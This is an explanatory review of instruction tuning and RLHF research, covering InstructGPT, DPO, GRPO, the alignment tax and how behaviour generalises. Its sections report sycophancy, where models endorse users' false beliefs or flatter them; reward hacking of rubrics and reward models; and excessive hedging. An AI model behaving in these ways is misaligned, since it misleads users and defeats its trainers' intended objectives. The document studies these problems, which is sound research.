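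Ouyang and colleagues say they care most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but they postponed training the model to refuse requests because doing so raises difficult design questions. For instance, a model might refuse innocent requests, and the acceptable level of risk varies by application. Without this training, InstructGPT follows most harmful instructions.

InstructGPT's labellers were not told to put truthfulness first during training, so its gains in truthfulness may understate what the method can achieve. Its weak results on harmful requests likewise reflect the labelling instructions more than RLHF itself.

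### What developers use now

Developers still use the basic sequence, but many have replaced the reward model, PPO or both. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on the open models of the research institute Ai2, describes supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The version that reasons before answering improved at each stage.

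DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. As *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it rearranges the RLHF objective so that no explicit reward model is necessary. It uses the same pairwise loss as InstructGPT's reward model, but in place of $r_\theta(x, y)$ it puts

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

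where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the SFT model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a maths answer with the known solution. Developers often combine this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes PPO's value function (*WildTrace*, 2026). GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. If two of four answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right ones are above the average of 0.5, so training makes them more probable. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. By contrast, *SWE-Critix* (2026)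 trains a model to judge whether a coding agent's work passes its tests, and keeps a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model even though a simple rule sets the reward.

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that the language model itself judges answers to these requests against written rubrics, replacing a reward model that outputs a single score. It also reports that reinforcement learning improves the model's judging as well as its answers. DeepSeek trains separate specialists this way, with GRPO, then trains one final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them.

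Feedback from AI models needs fewer human labels, but *RankBuffer* (2026) notes that AI judges are still influenced by an answer's length and position. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rubric is only a proxy for what people want and can become easier to exploit as the model adapts to it. This is the over-optimisation that InstructGPT's KL penalty was meant to limit.

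## What did InstructGPT's evaluations show about alignment with intent?

Contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's and judged that it followed instructions more reliably and made up fewer facts. The evidence that InstructGPT did what users intended is weaker, because the contractors had not written the requests and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

### Preferences at each stage of training

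In the main evaluation, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prefix meant to make it behave like an assistant, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT in 71 ± 4% of comparisons. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, then used the reward model to choose the best one.

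The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. For these requests, training on human feedback helped more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

Ouyang and colleagues report that each stage of training improved the results. Plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with the prefix did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with PPO did best. Adding pretraining text to PPO made little difference to preferences. The size of each improvement is less certain. InstructGPT won about the same share of comparisons against the SFT model (73.4 ± 2%) as against GPT-3 with the prefix (71%), so it is hard to tell how much SFT added beyond a good prompt.

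The test prompts favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The team therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, such as an unfinished list of baby names. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. InstructGPT also beat versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 data.

Contractors also labelled specific faults. InstructGPT kept to constraints such as a maximum of two paragraphs more often than GPT-3, and it missed the task altogether less often. It still had trouble with requests that set several constraints at once, such as one for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also hedged too much. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.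 They suspect they caused the hedging by telling contractors to reward humility.

### Truthfulness

On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, the answer should contain only information from the input. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to such tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI gives a breakdown by training stage, combined across model sizes, with a slightly lower figure for InstructGPT:

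| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information in closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced all of the improvement in the first row, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of it. Two features of the training data may explain this. The contractors' demonstrations were short, so the SFT model may have written less and had fewer chances to invent facts. And when contractors ranked answers for training, they put helpfulness above truthfulness, so the reward model may have favoured fuller answers even if some details were false.

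The pattern is different on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The SFT model did no better than GPT-3, and the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gain as "small but significant" when people rated the answers. Scores from an automatic classifier rose much more, but two of TruthfulQA's creators warned the team that these scores exaggerated the improvement.

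The smallest InstructGPT was an exception and did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 of the same size. Contractors had preferred this model's answers to those of the largest GPT-3, so preference is not a reliable sign of truthfulness. The pretraining text mixed into PPO may be responsible. By the automatic scores, the 1.3-billion-parameter model answered 54.6% of questions truthfully after PPO alone but only 29.7% with the pretraining text, compared with 31.2% for GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter model fell only from 75.5% to 71.2%. This fits the team's warning that pretraining text can reinforce undesirable behaviour.

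### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the team had the models continue partial sentences, some of them offensive. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the difference disappeared.

Average toxicity scores for the 175-billion-parameter models suggest that InstructGPT had become better than GPT-3 at following instructions about tone, whether or not they were benign. With no instruction, InstructGPT scored 0.234 and GPT-3 scored 0.231. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.196, while GPT-3's barely changed, at 0.233. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's score rose to 0.400, well above GPT-3's 0.285. InstructGPT also gave advice on stealing from a grocery store without getting caught, while GPT-3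 answered the same question with a list of further questions. If alignment is defined narrowly as doing what the user intends, InstructGPT's answer is the better one.

The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic who has finished a repair is "he" or "she". The team rescaled the model's probabilities for the two sentences to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

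$$H = -\sum_{i} P_i \log_2 P_i.$$

A model with no preference between the two sentences in a pair splits its probability evenly and has an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 79% to 21% gives 0.74. On Winogender, a set of such pairs about gender and occupations, InstructGPT showed no improvement, averaging 0.737 to GPT-3's 0.735. With the respectful prompt, InstructGPT scored 0.696 and GPT-3 0.796, so InstructGPT counts as more biased. But entropy measures only how certain a model is, so a model that always chose the less stereotypical sentence would also score badly. Ouyang and colleagues think InstructGPT may have become more certain of its choices, whether or not they are stereotypical.

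### The alignment tax

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the drop in a model's score on general tests after alignment training. The table shows the scores of models with 175 billion parameters on the four tests where Ouyang and colleagues reported a tax. Each cell gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score. PPO-ptx, the version also trained on pretraining text, is InstructGPT.

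| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about numbers in a passage | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| Translation, French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

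Mixing pretraining text into PPO training reversed most of the drop in few-shot benchmark scores and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level. The InstructGPT abstract's claim of "minimal performance regressions" is less accurate for zero-shot prompts. On DROP, PPO lowered the zero-shot score by 14 points, and adding pretraining text restored only 2 of them.

Some of the loss on DROP may come from the form of the answers rather than a loss of ability. DROP scores an answer by its overlap with a short reference such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer in a full sentence loses marks. Worked examples show the model the expected form, and with them InstructGPT was only 2 points behind GPT-3. Answer form doesn't explain the result for the model trained with PPO without pretraining text, which scored much lower than GPT-3 even with examples.

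This repair doubled the training time, because the team used eight pretraining examples for every answer generated in reinforcement learning. But the obvious alternative, strengthening the KL penalty, had failed to restore performance on SQuAD and DROP even at a hundred times the usual setting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can happen. It proves that the loss on an old task is limited by how far the new model's predictions differ from the old model's on that task's own inputs. The usual penalty measures the difference only on inputs from the current task, so it protects old abilities only if the two sets of inputs are similar. Few of the customers' prompts resembled a SQuAD passage, while the pretraining text was far more varied.

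### What later work found about the tax

Alignment training seems to lower test performance more in small models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports severe losses in Anthropic's smaller models, but "alignment bonuses" in those with 13 and 52 billion parameters, which improved on zero-shot tests and held steady on few-shot ones. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO alone lowered the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's few-shot SQuAD score by almost 18 points. Anthropic and OpenAI also used different training data and methods.

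*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found a pronounced tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Most techniques that reduced forgetting also weakened the effect of the alignment training. The best compromise was surprisingly simple, and consisted of averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}.$$

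Using different values of $\alpha$ for different layers worked better still. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) measured the alignment tax on Super-NaturalInstructions and found that it was smaller when the reward depended on the type of request.

Research from 2025 complicates the account of the KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the tuned and original models, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, and that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. But in InstructGPT, PPO reduced performance on SQuAD and translation far more than SFT did. The results are not directly comparable, since *RL's Razor* rewarded correct answers to tasks such as science questions, while InstructGPT's reward came from a model of human preferences. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation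 between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL divergence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. A small divergence on the new task is therefore a reasonable sign that old abilities have survived, but not a guarantee.

Tuning can cause other losses that benchmark scores don't measure. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from an aligned model, and for 40% of the questions all ten were effectively the same. Checking whether repeated answers vary is one way to detect a model's uncertainty, but on those questions it did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. This probably matters to social scientists who want to simulate survey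 respondents, though it may not matter to developers of assistants.

### New judges, languages and code

The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned only their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a second group of contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken a screening test. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.

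The reward model offers a second check. It predicted the choices of contractors left out of its training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those included in it. Guessing gives 50%, so the model kept almost nine tenths of its advantage over guessing.

Both tests show only that the preferences extend beyond individual contractors to similar people. The second group came from the same two suppliers, Upwork and Scale AI. Its members also agreed with each other slightly more often than those in the first group did (77% of the time, against 73%), so they weren't especially diverse. A test with people who might have objected to the first group's choices would have been more informative.

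The evidence on new domains is weaker. More than 96% of the training data was in English and very little involved code, yet InstructGPT could sometimes handle other languages and code. Asked in French for a story about a frog, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 wrote three more writing exercises. When the request was in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English. Asked what a list in a short program was for, it gave a sensible but not quite correct explanation. GPT-3 answered that question only about half the time.

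Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but they did not select among the answers. The examples show that InstructGPT can follow instructions in settings with little direct training. They did not count how often it succeeded, so later experiments were needed to measure that.

### Whose intent the evaluations measured

Contractors had to infer what a prompt's author wanted from its text alone. They marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of test prompts, and could have misread the others without knowing it. They also didn't know where an answer would appear. The team at first asked them whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the output.

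Contractors given the same prompt and guidelines agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If all comparisons were equally difficult and had two possible outcomes, each contractor would have taken the majority view about 84% of the time. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so some were probably easy and others almost evenly split. Most had only one judge, so the data rarely shows which were which.

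Ouyang and colleagues describe four limits on whose preferences InstructGPT reflects. One concerns the contractors, who were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and another concerns the researchers who wrote the contractors' guidelines.

The other two limits concern OpenAI's customers, who supplied InstructGPT's prompts. Their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company might want its chatbot to keep people on its site as long as possible, even if they would prefer a quick answer. The customers also did not represent everyone whom language models affect. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's own networks.

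The team claims only that the method can align a model with a particular group for a particular use, not that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. It also says that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. Averaging them is not always fair, since a text that mainly affects a minority should perhaps depend more on that minority's views. One proposal is to train models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, but someone would still have to decide which groups to include.

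### Why approval is not the same as intent

Choosing better judges would not remove every problem. Someone who asks a factual question normally wants a true answer, but may rate a false one higher if it agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. Other researchers also use the word for flattery and excessive reassurance.

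Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training a model to score well with a reward model sometimes made it less truthful. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that sycophantic answers seem cooperative and kind, so they can pass ordinary tests of helpfulness.

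Reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong one. If a policy maximises the reward minus InstructGPT's KL penalty, its probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes them add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. The SFT model agrees 40% of the time, and judges prefer the agreeable answer in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the best policy agrees 64% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it agrees 99% of the time. A real training run may stop well short of this, but the direction is the same.

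If judges instead preferred the correction by the same margin, the same calculation shows that the policy with $\beta$ at 0.1 would agree less than 1% of the time. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, the results of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* show that the effect depends on bias in the comparisons and is not an automatic consequence of RLHF.

Researchers disagree about how large that bias is in real data. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into the question "which response is better?", because agreement looks like quality and a choice between two answers cannot separate them. It concludes that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker and less uniform effect in three preference datasets after accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more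 validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This is evidence against the claim that preference data always teaches sycophancy, though the problem could still exist in particular subjects or datasets.

The consequences have nevertheless reached widely used products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The same paper cites 2025 research in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and other work in which they supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also describes a 2026 study in which users could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. If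 users prefer such advice, replacing InstructGPT's contractors with the people who wrote the prompts would not necessarily make a model serve users better.

InstructGPT's evaluations included no direct test of sycophancy. The nearest example is a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT replied that there were many theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. The ratings used in training may also have contributed, because OpenAI had told the contractors who produced them to put helpfulness above truthfulness. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends asking the same question on behalf of users with opposing views and scoring the answers separately for agreement and correctness, which could help separate the two explanations.

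## Do converted datasets or human-written data make the better instruction follower?

Models trained on converted datasets do better on academic tasks with short, checkable answers, while models trained on human-written prompts and answers do better on the open-ended requests that people send to assistants. Each kind of model has outperformed the other in a direct comparison, each time on a test that resembled its own training data.

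### OpenAI's test of the FLAN and T0 data

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's 1.2 million examples and, separately, on data from T0++. They sampled 1 million of the 96 million T0++ examples to keep the two datasets similar in size. Contractors then compared the resulting models' answers to customers' prompts with answers from InstructGPT and from the SFT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations without reinforcement learning.

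| Version of GPT-3 | How often contractors preferred it to the SFT model | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT to it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4 ± 2% | – |
| Tuned on FLAN data | 29.8 ± 2% | 78 ± 4% |
| Tuned on T0 data | 26.8 ± 2% | 79 ± 4% |

Comparing the FLAN and T0 models with InstructGPT doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning. The SFT model is a better comparison, since it, like the FLAN and T0 models, had only supervised fine-tuning. It beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time, despite training on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, compared with the FLAN model's 896,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues call the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which understates this result.

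Win rates against the SFT model can't replace the direct comparison. Applying the preference formula from InstructGPT's reward model to the figures in the first column gives a predicted win rate of 87% for InstructGPT over the FLAN model, but the measured rate was 78%.

The converted datasets did help. Contractors rated the FLAN and T0 models above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 given a well-chosen prefix.

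### How fair OpenAI's test was

As in OpenAI's main evaluation, the prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The choice of judges also gave it an advantage, because the same team of contractors had supplied its training data.

OpenAI also used its reward model to choose which version of the FLAN and T0 models to test, which probably helped them. The team scored each version's answers to a separate set of customers' prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, so the contractors judged the version they were most likely to prefer. The team chose the SFT model by reward score too. The FLAN model's reward stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have closed the gap. However, the team searched less thoroughly for good training settings for the converted datasets. It tried two learning rates (the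 size of each training update) for each dataset and five for the 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. Researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. It is also hard to build public datasets that cover the variety of users' requests. The team concludes that the most broadly capable model would train on both kinds of data.

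If the first explanation is right, converted datasets should do much better on a test made mostly of classification and short answers.

### The reverse result

*Super-NaturalInstructions* provides such a test. On its 119 held-out English tasks, Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 by ROUGE-L, InstructGPT 52.1 and the untuned GPT-3 45.0, although Tk-Instruct has only a sixteenth of InstructGPT's parameters. On 35 tasks in other languages, a multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1 and InstructGPT 52.8. Ignoring the question and copying the answer of an example in the prompt scored 50.3 on those tasks, only 2.5 points below InstructGPT.

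This time the test favoured Tk-Instruct. The team held out whole types of task, but the test prompts had the same layout as Tk-Instruct's training prompts, with a definition followed by two worked examples. An unfamiliar layout may have hurt T0, which scored 32.3, only about 2 points above an untuned T5. The team suspects that T0's training prompts were too different in style. The tasks are also skewed towards short answers, and a correct answer scores lower on ROUGE-L if it includes an explanation.

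The team checked the scores against human judgement. Crowdworkers compared answers with the reference answers on 60 of the tasks, and rated Tk-Instruct's at least as good 77% of the time. Across several models, these ratings correlated almost perfectly with the ROUGE-L scores (0.998). This is good evidence that ROUGE-L ranks models sensibly on these tasks, but not that the tasks resemble what users ask for. It is less of a concern that the team ran InstructGPT on 20 items per task instead of 100 to save money, which makes its score a little less precise. The team also could not rule out that InstructGPT had trained on some of the test tasks, but that would have helped InstructGPT.

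A more serious problem is that the "InstructGPT" in this test was not the model that Ouyang and colleagues describe. It was text-davinci-001, which OpenAI sold access to. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. OpenAI used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it later described as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that contractors had given the top rating. Tk-Instruct therefore beat a model trained on OpenAI's human data, but the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

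### One base model, two kinds of test

Tk-Instruct and InstructGPT also started from different pretrained models. *Self-Instruct* (2022) removes most of this difference by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and another on 50,000 from the T0 data. It then compares both models with text-davinci-001 on two tests.

The first test used the held-out tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, this time with only the definition in the prompt. GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 49.5, text-davinci-001 scored 40.8 and GPT-3 tuned on the T0 data scored 37.9. Both tuned versions of GPT-3 had trained on converted datasets, but only the one whose training data matched the test's style beat text-davinci-001. *Self-Instruct* attributes this advantage to the similar instructions and formatting. Without worked examples, Tk-Instruct's lead over text-davinci-001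 also fell from 10 points to 5.

For the second test, the researchers wrote 252 requests that users might make, in areas such as email, social media and programming. The people who wrote the requests rated each answer on a four-level scale. Text-davinci-001 did better than both versions of GPT-3 trained on converted data, including the one that had beaten it on the first test. This reversal is stronger evidence than either team's original result, because the models share a base and only the test changed.

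The experiment also suggests that people may not need to write the data. The researchers had GPT-3 generate 52,000 instructions, with inputs and answers, from 175 seed tasks. In a sample of 200, only 54% had a valid instruction, input and answer. GPT-3 trained on this flawed data still did much better on the 252 requests than GPT-3 trained on either converted collection. When answers with minor errors counted as acceptable, it was only 5% behind text-davinci-001.

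Performance on the 252 user requests kept improving up to about 16,000 generated instructions, while performance on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks levelled off after a few hundred. This fits Ouyang and colleagues' explanation that users' requests are more varied than public datasets.

### Twelve data sources on one base model

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison in *How Far Can Camels Go?* They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of twelve datasets, all in the same chat format. One was a sample of 100,000 examples from Flan 2022, the larger successor to the data in OpenAI's test.

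Two of the other datasets, Dolly and Open Assistant, consist of prompts and answers that people wrote from scratch. ShareGPT consists of chatbot conversations that users shared. The human mixture combines Flan 2022, chain-of-thought data, Dolly and Open Assistant. The Tülu mixture adds ShareGPT and two sets of model-written answers.

The last column below gives results on AlpacaEval, which has 805 open-ended instructions. The score is how often GPT-4 judges a model's answer better than one from text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model.

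| Training data | MMLU | BBH, step by step | Questions in 11 languages (TydiQA) | Writing code | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2% |
| Flan 2022 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2% |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1% |
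| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5% |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0% |
| Tülu mixture | 49.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5% |

Flan 2022 produced the highest MMLU score of any dataset and the lowest AlpacaEval win rate. Open Assistant barely improved MMLU but won more than half of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. A developer who looked at only one of these tests would misjudge how the datasets perform on the other.

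The length of a dataset's answers predicts the AlpacaEval results better than whether people wrote them. Training on Dolly, which people wrote, gave a win rate of only 13.7%, while the best result came from ShareGPT, whose answers were written by chatbots. Open Assistant's answers are nearly seven times as long on average as Flan 2022's, and ShareGPT's are more than eleven times as long. Across the models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4, which judged the answers, was merely counting tokens, since it does well on other tasks, but they warn that its preferences may hide differences in ability.

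Ratings by 18 researchers and students support this warning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Tülu mixture scored higher in GPT-4's evaluation than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture. But the human raters marked more of the larger model's answers as acceptable. A longer answer can win a comparison even if it contains a significant error.

However, length is unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's result. The demonstrations used to train its SFT model were mostly short, yet contractors clearly preferred that model to the one trained on FLAN. This advantage probably came at least partly from training on the kinds of requests customers make.

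AlpacaEval may also favour some of the data sources. Of its 805 instructions, 188 come from a test set written by the Open Assistant project. But sharing a source with the test is evidently not enough to do well on it, since another 252 instructions come from the *Self-Instruct* researchers, and LLaMA trained on the Self-Instruct data won only 5.0% of comparisons.

The conversational data also reduced toxicity and improved truthfulness, both of which matter for alignment with intent. On ToxiGen, the model trained on Flan 2022 produced hate speech or other toxic text 61.4% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the one trained on Open Assistant. On TruthfulQA, 33.4% of the Flan 2022 model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 48.6% of the Open Assistant model's. The Dolly model was again close to the Flan 2022 model on truthfulness, at 32.9%, but was more toxic, at 78.9%.

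Converted datasets can damage abilities as well. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions lowered LLaMA's score on BBH from 39.3 to 4.5 when the prompts called for step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that models forget how to reason this way when their training data contains little of it. Conversational data lowered scores on TydiQA, and the team attributes this to the small amount of text in languages other than English. Long answers may also have contributed, because the test measures overlap with a reference answer.

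The Tülu mixture had the best average score, 45.2, which fits Ouyang and colleagues' advice to combine the two kinds of data. The human mixture averaged 39.2, below the 42.0 for ShareGPT alone. It kept almost all of Flan 2022's gain on MMLU, but its AlpacaEval win rate was well below Open Assistant's. Open Assistant supplied only about a seventh of the examples in that mixture, so a larger share might have preserved more of its effect.

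The base model mattered about as much as the data. After training on the Tülu mixture, OPT averaged 22.2 across all the tests and Llama 2 averaged 45.7, though both had about 7 billion parameters. This gap is a good reason to distrust comparisons between models with different base models, such as Tk-Instruct and InstructGPT.

Later open models had the opposite weakness to FLAN. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), models such as Tülu 2 did well in chat evaluations but lagged in mathematics and on IFEval, which tests checkable constraints. The Tülu 3 models were trained on data chosen for particular skills, with further stages of training after supervised fine-tuning.

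### Where developers use FLAN data now

Ai2 now trains its OLMo models on FLAN data before fine-tuning begins. At the end of pretraining, its developers add a stage called midtraining, which uses a smaller, higher-quality data mixture to improve skills such as mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the midtraining data for OLMo 2 includes FLAN. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which reproduces the composition of that data, lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN. FLAN makes up about 17% of the 50- and 100-billion-token mixtures and 11% of the 300-billion-token mixture, even though the developers used the FLAN data twice in the largest mixture.

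According to *OLMoE* (2024), the developers of OLMoE, another Ai2 model, trained its January 2025 version on the same 100-billion-token mixture and then applied Tülu 3's fine-tuning methods. This order fits Wang and colleagues' results. FLAN data can teach the model to answer many kinds of question, and later training on other data can correct its tendency to answer in a few words.

FLAN's share has since fallen. Ettinger and colleagues report that it supplies 5% of the 100 billion midtraining tokens for Olmo 3. Another 1.1% comes from data that Ai2 had assembled for supervised fine-tuning of Tülu 3. The developers evidently still consider FLAN worth including, but these shares don't measure how much it improves the model.

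Even 5 billion tokens is about 20 times as much text as Wei and colleagues used to train the original FLAN. So a "base" Olmo 3 model has already had far more FLAN-style instruction tuning than FLAN had. Comparing it with its fine-tuned version raises the problem Hewitt and colleagues warned about.

Midtraining on FLAN also makes it harder to find tasks that are new to the model. *OLMo-Detect* notes that the developers removed items in their evaluation benchmarks from FLAN. This prevents the model from training on the test questions, but FLAN's other datasets still contain many tasks of the same types. In 2021, Wei and colleagues counted a task as unseen only if they had excluded the whole cluster of similar datasets from training. Many of the benchmarks would no longer count as unseen by that standard.

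## How far does trained behaviour extend beyond the training data, wanted or not?

Fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour in subjects, languages and situations that the training data did not cover. This can be useful, as when a model tuned only on English tasks also gets better at tasks in other languages. It can also be harmful, as when a model tuned on risky financial advice starts giving bad answers about unrelated subjects. Reinforcement learning often generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but much of the difference seems to come from the data and the length of training.

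### Human feedback and unfamiliar prompts

InstructGPT beat the SFT model on prompts much like those in its training data. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF keeps this advantage over SFT on less familiar prompts. They compared SFT and RLHF versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They also tested a third method, which sampled 16 answers from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This method uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps separate the effects of the reward model from those of reinforcement learning.

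Models trained to summarise Reddit posts were tested on summarising news articles. Models trained on general instructions were tested on the prompts in AlpacaEval and on a harder set in which each prompt contained several steps. GPT-4 judged every answer against a reference answer.

RLHF beat SFT on all of these tests, but a model can win on unfamiliar prompts by being stronger overall, without generalising any better. Kirk and colleagues therefore also measured the generalisation gap, the drop in win rate from familiar to unfamiliar prompts. The gap was about the same for all three methods on news articles and on AlpacaEval, and RLHF had a clearly smaller gap only on the multi-step prompts. Kirk and colleagues write in the abstract that RLHF "generalises better than SFT to new inputs", but in the discussion they more accurately call the results on such measures "mixed".

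RLHF also made outputs more alike. Across 16 summaries of the same text, the RLHF model varied its wording and meaning much less than the SFT model did. A stronger KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to the SFT model, reduced diversity further and lowered quality. The evidence for this loss of diversity comes only from summarisation. Early tests on the instruction-following models found no meaningful difference, perhaps because the diversity measures suit short outputs.

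### Changing the rules of a task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, made a stronger claim about reinforcement learning, this time with a program setting the reward. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images as input, then tested it under changed rules.

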